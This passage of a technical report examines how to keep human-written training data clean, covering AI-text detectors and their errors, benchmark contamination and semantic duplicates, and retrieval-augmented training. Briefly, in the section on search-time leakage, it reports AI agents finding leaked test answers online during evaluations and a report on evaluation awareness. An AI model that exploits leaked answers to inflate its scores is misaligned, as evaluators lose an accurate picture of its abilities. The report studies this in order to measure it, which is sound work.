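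Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing their fine-tuning answers to contain only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. The resulting model, TypewriterLM, followed instructions about as well as some other historical models, but met the strict standard on only 6.2% of events before its cutoff. The rule may not explain the low score, since TypewriterLM is also smaller than talkie and had much less text to learn from. Some modern influence also remained, because Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions.

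*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses fewer resources by having a small modern model screen ordinary fine-tuning examples and keep only "timeless" ones. This removes time-specific facts but not modern phrasing. Style is hard to control in any case. *Chronologic* (2026) found talkie only modestly good at imitating a particular decade, perhaps partly because talkie's corpus probably contains more text from the later decades. It also found that no model was fully free of a shared language-model style.

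### How much recent text is machine-written

talkie's developers could at least assume that people wrote everything published before 1931. A developer collecting essays today can't. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, covering 2019 to 2026. They estimate that about 24% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

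| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central websites | 11.6% |
| Least central websites | 27.5% |

A site is central if many other well-linked sites link to it. Small businesses, local groups and personal sites make up most of the least central tier, where machine-written text is most common. This tier is also the place to look for ordinary people's writing, so adding that writing to a corpus risks adding machine-written text too.

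These figures describe web pages, and a curated collection could have a much higher or lower share of machine-written text. They also count human writing that a model has revised. The developer has to decide whether an essay counts as human if its author asked a chatbot to correct the grammar or rearrange the argument. The simplest protection is to use only essays from before 2022, when very little machine-written text was online. But this would exclude everything people have written about their dilemmas since then.

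### How detectors work, and how they fail

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. Open Pangram is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, compares how unpredictable a text is to one language model with how unpredictable that model's predictions are to a second model. A low ratio of the first to the second suggests machine authorship. Using a ratio adjusts for subject matter, since an essay about an unusual hobby is hard for any model to predict, whoever wrote it.

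Both detectors flag a text when its score crosses a threshold. Visokay and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. They then ran the detectors on pages from before 2022, where they could treat almost every flag as a mistake. Open Pangram's false-alarm rate was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered by website, which suggests that page templates caused some of them.

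The detectors also missed many machine-written texts. On one benchmark, each caught about 72% of the fully machine-written English texts, but in other languages Open Pangram caught 36% and Binoculars 15%. The benchmark's machine text came from models of about 2023, though. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, caught 71% of the non-English texts and flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

The two detectors made mistakes almost independently on human-written English pages, and both flagged the same page only about 0.3% of the time. Removing only the texts that both flag would therefore keep nearly all human writing, but it would also keep any machine-written text that either detector missed.

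The 28.5% figure shows that errors can be unevenly distributed, but it comes from pages that include menus and templates, so it doesn't establish that detectors are biased against bilingual writers. A developer should test for that bias directly, using essays from each group that are known to be human-written. False alarms can also harm writers. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report no conclusive finding.

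### Filtering the archive

Suppose a model wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 essays in the invented archive, and a detector catches 90% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate. It removes 900 machine-written essays and 90 human ones. Of the 9,010 that remain, 100 are machine-written, or about 1.1%. In general, if m is the machine-written share, s the share of it that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

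share left = m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

A detector with a catch rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, which is closer to Open Pangram's measured performance on English, would remove 405 human essays, and 3.2% of the remaining essays would be machine-written. When fewer essays are machine-written, a larger share of those removed are human. If only 100 were machine-written, the first detector would remove 90 of them and 99 human essays.

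A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% can still wrongly flag some groups of writers much more often than others. If 900 of the 9,000 human essays were by people writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flagged 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, it would remove about 50 of the 900 essays and 40 of the other 8,100. A developer who had weighted the archive would need to recalculate the weights after filtering, or have someone check the flagged essays by hand.

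### Which text a retriever prefers

The 1.1% left in the archive could have a disproportionate influence if the retriever ranks it above other text. Earlier studies reported that retrievers generally rank machine-written text above human-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026) found in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* that this bias depends on how the retriever was trained.

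They used two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (general questions), in which each human passage had a rewrite by the language model Llama 2 with the same meaning. They put both versions in one store and scored how well the retriever ranked each kind. At the top rank, the score is the percentage of questions for which the relevant human passage (H) or its machine-written version (M) came first. The difference relative to the average of the two is

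relative Δ = (H − M) / [(H + M) / 2] × 100%

The paper prints the formula without halving the sum, but its results match this version. Positive values mean a preference for human text. The results for one retriever, Contriever, show how far training can move it:

| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only, without labelled questions | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| Then MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
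| Then human passages from the same collection | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Then Llama 2 rewrites of those passages | −57.1% | −49.7% |

MS MARCO is a large set of search questions and passages that developers commonly use to train retrievers. After training on it, four retrievers tended to rank machine text above human text in seven of eight tests. In three of the eight, however, the retriever had favoured machine text more strongly before training, so MS MARCO moved it towards human text. Xion and Nejdl therefore overstate the result when they describe the shift towards machine text as consistent.

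It is also unclear which features of a text lead the retrievers to score it higher. Xion and Nejdl compared each human passage with its rewrite, and the version that was more predictable to the retriever got the higher relevance score only about half the time, as would be expected by chance. This result does not support the popular explanation that retrievers favour predictable text.

If a system drew five essays at random from the filtered archive, it would retrieve at least one machine-written essay for about 5% of questions. If the retriever were twice as likely to pick those essays, the figure would be about 10%. The archive has no matched pairs like those in the experiment, so the retriever's bias there could be smaller or larger. The developer can measure it by having a model rewrite a few hundred essays and checking which versions the retriever ranks higher.

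## Removing test questions and their equivalents

An archive written entirely by people can still contain the answers to the tests a developer later uses to judge the model. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with agreed answers. Benchmark questions often come from the same exams, textbooks and contests that supply curated teaching material.

### Why teaching material contains test questions

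The medical benchmark MedMCQA takes its questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams. Candidates want past questions with worked answers, so revision sites, question banks and forums republish them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. A developer who collects good explanations of medical problems will probably also collect test questions and their answers.

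*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) searched samples of four web corpora for any run of 13 words that also appears in one of 12 benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value, matched 4.91% of the questions in the science benchmark SciQ, while the other three corpora matched between 0.15% and 0.64%. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, FineWeb-Edu matched 1.39% and the others matched between 0.37% and 0.64%.

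Some quality filters directly select text that resembles test questions. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) trained one to prefer web pages whose embeddings are close to those of the official practice questions for nine benchmarks. Such pages may well resemble the test questions too.

### Matching words and characters

The standard check looks for wording that training documents share with test questions. A program stores every run of 13 consecutive words from each test question in an index. A 40-word question gives 40 − 13 + 1 = 28 runs. The program then searches the index for every 13-word run in each training document, and the developer removes any document with a match.

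Developers disagree about how long a matching run should be. *K2-Horizon* used runs of 8 tokens, while Anthropic used 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Short runs catch more copies but also flag stock phrases. Long runs can miss copies with small edits. For example, changing only words 13, 26 and 39 of a 40-word question leaves no run of 13 words intact.

Substring matching compares characters instead of words. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters, which can catch a copied fragment too short to contain 13 words.

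MinHash estimates how much two whole documents overlap. The quantity of interest is the Jaccard similarity, the number of short runs that both documents contain divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two documents have 100 runs each and share 90, their Jaccard similarity J is 90/110, or 0.82. Computing J for every pair in a large corpus would take too long, so MinHash estimates it. It applies a function that turns each run into an arbitrary number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is J, so the fraction of matches across, say, 128 functions is a good estimate of J. The method is better at finding near-identical documents than at finding a question quoted on a long page, because a page with 10,000 runs that includes all 100 from a test question has a J of only 0.01.

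### Two ways to flatten a list

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes the question "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." A correct function turns [1, [2, [3, 4]], 5] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The official solution keeps a stack of lists still to process, takes items from the end and reverses the result. Olmo 3's training text contains a function that does the same job but works from the start of the list and calls itself whenever it reaches another list.

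Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found this pair for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. A model that has learned to write the second function can answer the test question, yet none of the standard checks would connect the two. The question has only ten words, so it can't contain a run of 13 words. The programs share a few short strings such as "isinstance(", all far below 50 characters, and overlap very little overall.

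Besides rewritten solutions, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions of a question, and synthetic data as kinds of semantic duplicate. All of these can remain in a corpus after the original question is removed.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes harder problems that contain the test problem as a special case. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its fine-tuning data, about 260 GB of text, for duplicates of questions in four benchmarks.

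They first embedded the text and ranked it by cosine similarity to each test question. A high score alone doesn't establish duplication, so for MBPP and the programming-contest benchmark CodeForces, they had a language model judge up to 100 close matches per question from each of five training datasets. A stronger model then reviewed the pairs the first model flagged.

The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of CodeForces questions. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces questions, so finding the rest required checking more distant matches. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge recognised at least 96% of the equivalent or nearly identical problems. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates.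 The true share for CodeForces is therefore probably higher than 75.9%, especially since the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data.

The researchers then checked how many of the confirmed pairs each standard method would have removed:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character substring (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
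| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash plus a 13-word check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo team had already run its own removal for Olmo 3, so some of the easier cases were probably gone before this comparison. The methods still clearly miss most semantic duplicates. Ordinary mistakes also let exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The team has since fixed this.

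The definition of a duplicate is broad enough to include problems with different statements that share only an algorithm, which made up 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string, and its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list. Spotting that connection might be considered a skill. The 100% figure for MBPP also partly reflects how basic the benchmark is, because any large collection of code will contain functions that flatten lists or find the volume of a sphere.

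### What training on duplicates does

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on both halves. They also used a control test in a similar subject to check whether any improvement went beyond the benchmark. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries with two suspects. The MuSR semantic duplicates discussed below keep the reasoning needed for the answer but change the facts about the innocent suspect.

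| Training material | Seen half | Held-out half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, duplicates of half the questions raised the score on the other half by about 22 points, while the control's score barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the improvement extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, however, semantic duplicates gave no benefit, and one heavily altered version lowered the score by more than 8 points.

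Those runs used far more duplicates than a normal training set would contain, so the researchers also tried a realistic rate. For an MBPP question, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were true duplicates, or 4 in 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 questions to 10,000 ordinary examples. A control run used 10,000 ordinary examples and no duplicates. The scores below are for the held-out half.

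| Model | Control run, 10 passes | With duplicates, 10 passes | Gain after 10 passes | Gain after 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points | 12.6 |

Calling this "realistic" needs some qualification, because the rate comes from elementary programming exercises and the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Every seen question had its four duplicates in the training set at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the set. Ten passes is also more than most instruction tuning uses, and Olmo 3's gain had not yet appeared after five. Part of its later gain came from the control run's fall from 57.4% to 51.0%.

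The evidence that the improvement is shallow is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, where Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing would give about 24%, so the model may have been too weak at it for any improvement to show. The control for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was a set of science questions. The best-matched control was HumanEval, which like MBPP is a set of Python exercises. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Either the model learned some programming that carried over, or the training items also duplicated HumanEval questions.

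The researchers also trained on the most similar non-duplicate text, found little or no benefit, and conclude that topical similarity doesn't explain the gains. For MuSR, however, the highest cosine similarity in the corpus was only about 0.4, and none of that text resembled a MuSR problem. A fairer comparison would be to train on new murder mysteries from the same generator that match no test question. If those helped just as much, the model would be benefiting from practice at this type of puzzle, not specifically from the duplicates.

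### Why the usual correction fails

Suppose a developer finds that 20% of a test's questions were in the training data. The model gets 90% of those right and 60% of the others, so its score is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

The usual correction is to drop the seen questions and report the score on the rest, 60%, which puts the inflation at 6 points. This assumes that the seen and unseen questions are equally hard. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) warns that choosing a detection method by the size of the effect it finds can favour one that merely flags easy questions.

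The correction also assumes that training on the seen questions did not improve the model's score on the others. If the model would have scored 50% without the contaminated data, the true inflation is 16 points and the correction accounts for only 6 of them. In the MuSR experiment it would account for none, because the model scored 87.5% on the seen half and 87.9% on the held-out half, both far above the original 66%.

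Several well-known findings that contamination had little effect rely on this comparison. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that removing contaminated questions changed exam scores only slightly, raising them about as often as lowering them, and concluded that contamination hardly affected the results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, as contaminated but estimated virtually no effect on performance. These findings are evidence against a large advantage confined to the flagged questions, but they can't rule out one spread across the whole test. Measuring that kind of advantage requires a control run without the contaminated documents, which is expensive for pretraining but often affordable for fine-tuning.

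*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a harsher correction that marks every leaked question wrong, which gives 48% in the example. The researchers gave four base models (models without instruction tuning) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's questions with their official solutions, including a typo. Across 20 benchmarks, the correction lowered its average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. Some of that drop is unfair, since the model could presumably have solved some leaked questions anyway. But the result shows that some developers still weren't removing even exact copies in late 2026.

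### Finding the answers during the test

A model with a clean training corpus can still find a test's answers if it searches the web while taking the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions on GitHub.

Wang and colleagues measured this on six medical benchmarks with Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web repeatedly before answering. An earlier method from 2025 looked for visits to the data-hosting site Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues distinguished search results that merely pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that contained both the question and the answer. Only the last kind consistently helped the agent. It retrieved such pages for 24% of MedMCQA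 questions, but for less than 10% of the questions in each of the other benchmarks.

On MedMCQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 19% just before it found a leaked answer to 79% on the next step. The 19% is artificially low because it counts questions the agent had not yet answered as wrong. Leaked answers had a much smaller effect on the overall score. The agent scored about 87% on the whole benchmark and about 85% (calculated from the published counts) on the questions with no leaked answer.

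The paper's headline figure of up to 4% score inflation apparently comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions where its searches never returned a suspicious web address. But it found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers could have directly added at most 2 percentage points.

In a check of 100 questions from another medical benchmark, MedQA, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added little to its score. Valyu, which appears to search restricted sources such as the PubMed index of medical papers, found no leaked MedQA answers. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A curated retrieval store is therefore safe for testing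 only if the test questions come from sources outside it.

### When overlap is rare or harmless

Exact overlap is often small. *K2-Horizon* reports matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any of its datasets. In Kim and colleagues' search, nine of the 12 benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their questions in any one corpus. They also raised scores on seven benchmarks by choosing training documents with vocabulary similar to the benchmarks'. When they deleted the matching documents before retraining a model, it kept 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain.

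Training text that matches a test question doesn't necessarily contain the answer. The benchmark BoolQ supplies a passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it, so a corpus can contain the passage without the answer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) makes the same point about other questions with high overlap. The most direct evidence is from *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which trained models on data with and without the matching text and found no consistent advantage for either.

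Even deliberate contamination can raise scores less than a much larger set of clean training examples does. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six entire benchmarks, repeated three times, along with ordinary examples. That model scored 10.8 points higher on average than a model trained on 15,000 clean examples, but 8 points lower than one trained on 1.2 million.

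The removal experiments are good evidence that a few copies of test questions in a huge pretraining corpus do little harm. They are weaker evidence about semantic duplicates, because the researchers matched words, and both versions of the training data could contain the same rewritten questions. They are also less relevant to fine-tuning on a small curated collection, where each document has more influence.

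### Better removal and better tests

A developer can also remove semantic duplicates by searching for them as Spiesberger and colleagues did. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a system that does this, using a judge model to distinguish copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods from harmless similarities of style. The system removed 20,671 examples. These made up about 0.09% of the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data but matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. A low rate of contaminated documents therefore doesn't mean that few test questions are affected.

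However, thorough removal can delete material the model needs. A coding model should know how to flatten a list, and deleting every example would make a test more valid but the model worse at coding, so it is often better to change the test.

New tests help for a while. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in August 2024. Eighteen months later, it abandoned the benchmark because of flawed tests and leakage into training data, and recommended a newer one (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Altering an old test is easier than writing a new one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that small changes to 89 coding tasks cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 83.8% to 68.0%, though the changed tasks may simply have been harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording MMLU questions lowered accuracy by an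 average of 7.0 points. Contamination may not explain that whole drop, since *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording can move performance in either direction.

Private tests keep their questions out of training data and search results, as long as nobody leaks them. But outsiders can't check the answer key, and testing a model on its developer's servers reveals the questions to that developer. Secrecy also doesn't prevent semantic duplicates, because a secret question about flattening lists has as many equivalents in the training data as a public one.

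Dated tests use material from after the model's cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed after that date and compares the model's results on them with its results on earlier facts. This works well for testing knowledge if the stated cutoff is accurate and the model can't search the web. It is less useful for testing reasoning, because a new contest problem may need an algorithm from a decades-old textbook.

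Each remedy leaves gaps, so published scores should come with the checks behind them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks for leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score has the same weakness as the usual correction, so it also helps to follow Spiesberger and colleagues' advice and add a related control test on which the model scores well above chance.

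Semantic duplicates are harder to define for the invented archive. Two essays about reporting a colleague who is also a friend may call for different answers if one colleague pads expense claims and the other works drunk on a hospital ward. Deleting every essay on that theme would remove much of what the developer wanted. It would be more practical to commission new dilemmas for the test and keep them out of the training data and the retrieval store. The developer could then train a second model without the essays closest to those dilemmas and compare the two models' scores.

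## Using retrieved human reasoning during training

Once the essays are clean, a developer can fine-tune a model on them or store them in a database for the finished system to search. Several newer methods combine these approaches by retrieving documents during training. The idea goes back to REALM, a 2020 Google system that trained a retriever and a language model together, and to DeepMind's RETRO (2021), which retrieved passages from a huge text database while learning to predict text.

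The newer methods differ mainly in which text the loss covers. Text that appears only in the prompt can affect the weights only through the predictions that follow it. For example, the archive might contain an essay by a woman who had promised her father that he would never go into a care home, but moved him into one after he twice left the gas on. She also mentions his Parkinson's disease and the debts of a neighbour who used to look in on him.

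### Turning retrieved documents into examples

*CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) starts with 8 or 32 hand-written examples of a task, each with a source text, an instruction and a good answer. A retriever then searches 383 million documents from the web, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and WikiHow for those most similar to the examples. A language model rewrites each retrieved document as a new example in the same format, and the developer fine-tunes on the results. People therefore supply much of the content, but a model writes the answers that the fine-tuned model learns to produce.

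Increasing the number of training examples from 32 to 25,000 raised accuracy from 65.7% to 80.4% on biology questions and from 39.1% to 48.0% on medical ones. Training on the biology benchmark's own 1,192 human-made examples gave 92.7% accuracy on the biology questions. But on four other biology tests, the CRAFT model averaged 66.5% and the model trained on human-made examples averaged 65.8%. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that CRAFT data generalises better, but a gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence for that.

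Retrieving more documents made the training data worse for one task, writing recipes. As the dataset grew, the retriever returned less relevant pages, and the rewriting model sometimes merged several recipes into one. One list of ingredients began with salad greens and ended with a scoop of ice cream. An archive of 10,000 essays would run out of relevant material much sooner than a collection of 383 million documents.

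CRAFT might turn the daughter's essay into the question "Should I break a promise to my father to keep him safe?" and an answer based on her reasons. Since the loss covers her verdict, many such examples could shift the model's opinions. If the answer mentions Parkinson's or the neighbour's debts, the model also has to learn to produce details that aren't in the question, which encourages memorisation. The retrieved essays could also skew towards graduates if graduates write the examples that guide the search.

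Retrieval that starts from test questions can also aim the training data at the tests without copying any question, so a search for shared wording could easily find nothing. In *Logics-STEM*, for example, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a model on several benchmarks and retrieved 30 documents for each question it got wrong. They had another model write two new questions and answers from each document, trained on these, and then reported scores on some of the same benchmarks.

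The published scores show little sign of inflation, though. Training on documents retrieved for science questions the model had failed raised the score on GPQA, a science benchmark, by only 0.7 points over reinforcement learning without those documents. It raised the score on a mathematics contest by 5.8 points, although the search had not been based on mathematics questions. Keeping test questions out of the search queries would still be safer.

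### Passages in the prompt but outside the loss

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, put retrieved passages into the training prompt and fine-tune the model on an answer that reasons from them. A stronger model writes the answers with the same passages in view. For a question x, retrieved passages R(x) and an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, R(x), y_<t), summed over t = 1 to T

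where y_<t means the answer's earlier tokens. The sum leaves out the tokens of the question and the passages, which is what masking them from the loss means.

Masking should discourage memorisation because the passage makes facts in the answer easy to predict. Suppose the model gives the next token, a drug's name, a probability of 0.05 without the passage and 0.9 with it. The passage cuts the loss from 3.0 to 0.1. It also makes the weight update from that token smaller, because the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.95 to 0.1. More of the training signal then comes from steps that the passage doesn't make easy, such as deciding which fact matters. Wang, Yu and colleagues found this pattern. When they included more of each retrieved document, the loss on named entities fell, and the loss on the remaining words grew relative to it.

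Masking can't fully prevent memorisation. The answers restate parts of the passages, the loss covers those restatements, and training went through the data five times, so small updates could still add up to a memorised fact. Text outside the loss may also be memorised. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that open models reproduced post-training data, including prompts from reinforcement learning.

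The closest test of the masking argument is OpenAI's *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on data that included invented records with secret codes. The target answer always contained the code, but the input only sometimes showed it. When the input showed the code, models learned to copy it and could not recall it later when the input didn't show it, even after extensive repetition. Models could memorise the code after a few repetitions if the input hid it during training.

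This is good evidence that a model memorises less of what the answer copies from a passage when that passage is visible in the prompt. But the secrets were short codes, and a striking sentence from an essay might be memorised differently. The result also shows that the danger in any of these designs comes from details that appear in the answer but not in the prompt.

Wang, Yu and colleagues compared RARE with fine-tuning on answers without passages and adding retrieval only at test time. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with averages calculated from the published results:

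| Method | MedQA (medical exams) | CoVERT (Covid claims) | CaseHOLD (law) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no fine-tuning | 73.5% | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning without passages, then retrieval | 83.0% | 41.7% | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| RARE | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.8% | 74.8% |

RARE's advantage varies by dataset. It is about a point or less on MedQA and CaseHOLD, and leaving out CoVERT reduces the average advantage over the other fine-tuned model from 6.7 points to 3.7. All these scores measure accuracy with the passages available, so they can't show whether RARE's model memorised less.

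RARE would put the daughter's essay in the prompt while the model learned to answer a related question. The model could copy her father's diagnosis from the essay, so the diagnosis would be less likely to end up in the weights. The model could easily copy her verdict too, so it might absorb less of her opinion and more of a habit of agreeing with whichever essay it retrieves. That would make lasting shifts in the model's opinions less likely, but a skewed retrieval store would then slant its answers more. RARE's experiments use questions with agreed answers and test neither effect.

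### Retrieving what is likely to help

How alike two problems look is an unreliable guide to whether they need the same method. In *Learning to Reason by Analogy via Retrieval-Augmented Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore train a retriever to find solutions that should help, even if they concern another subject. Their method, RA-RFT, then uses those solutions in reinforcement learning.

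An ideal retriever would rank each solved problem c by how likely the model is to answer question q correctly after reading it. Measuring this would take many attempts for every pair, so Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether two problems share a transferable method. They then trained the retriever on those judgements with the loss

L = −log [exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, c)/τ)]

Here s is the retriever's similarity score, c⁺ is a solution the judge considered useful, and the sum runs over all candidates. The constant τ, set to 0.05, controls how much small differences in score matter. With two candidates, if the useful one scores 0.75 and a misleading lookalike scores 0.80, the loss is 1.31. Swapping the scores lowers it to 0.31. Training thus moves useful solutions up the ranking, although their usefulness is GPT-4o's prediction, not a measured benefit.

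During reinforcement learning, the prompt contains a new problem and the top-ranked solution to a different one. The model writes 16 attempts, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training program converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model learns nothing if all 16 attempts fail, and a helpful example makes that less common. For example, raising the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 10% raises the chance of at least one success from 28% to 81%. The loss covers only the model's own attempts, not the retrieved solution.

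Xiao and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four mathematics contests:

| Training and retrieval | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without retrieval | 43.3% |
| The same, with retrieval added only at test time | 37.7% |
| RA-RFT with a general-purpose retriever | 38.5% |
| RA-RFT with a reasoning retriever, before training on GPT-4o's labels | 40.7% |
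| RA-RFT with that retriever, after training on the labels | 47.4% |

For one problem about arranging people in chairs, the retriever returned a solution to a problem about colouring the corners of a polygon. RA-RFT then got 13 of 32 attempts right, compared with 1 of 32 for reinforcement learning without retrieval. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RA-RFT's average gain over reinforcement learning alone was smaller, at 2.6 points.

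The paper describes RA-RFT as robust to imperfect retrieval. This claim has some support, since GPT-4o considered even the best retriever's top-ranked solution useful only 43.5% of the time. But the other three retrievers all led to lower scores than training with no retrieval, including a general-purpose one trained on the same labels (40.5%). A developer who can't train a good retriever would probably do better without this method.

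The training objective also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate fixed solutions, adding a retrieved example to the prompt raised its average only from 39.7% to 40.5%. They did not test the RA-RFT model without retrieval, so it isn't clear whether training made it better at mathematics or only at using examples.

The solutions in this experiment were also machine-written, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about human reasoning. A good retriever for the archive might match the care-home essay with a question about reporting a friend who drinks at work, since both involve a conflict between loyalty and someone's safety. But no automatic checker can mark the answer correct, so the developer would need a person or another model to judge the attempts. That judge's preferences could shift the model's opinions more than the essay did. The father's diagnosis would be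 fairly unlikely to end up in the model's weights unless the model repeated it in attempts that earned a high reward.

### Rewriting expert solutions

An expert's solution skips steps and usually leaves out the false starts and corrections through which a reasoning model reaches an answer. Imitating such solutions trains the model to jump to results it can't yet derive. When Mendes and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on human solutions, it did very well on the training problems but got worse at new ones.

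DAIL uses a frozen copy of the student model as a teacher. The teacher receives the expert's solution, while the student receives only the problem. In the version for reasoning models, the student proposes each token of a new solution. The teacher accepts any token to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.8 and replaces the others with its own choice. The resulting solution follows the expert's approach in a style close to the model's own.

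A teacher that knows the answer can also force a bad derivation to reach it. DAIL tries to discourage this with another copy of the model, which sees only a list of the solution's intermediate results and so tends to jump between them. The loss, added up over the tokens, is

L = D(student, teacher) − 0.1 × D(student, shortcut copy)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the copy that takes shortcuts.

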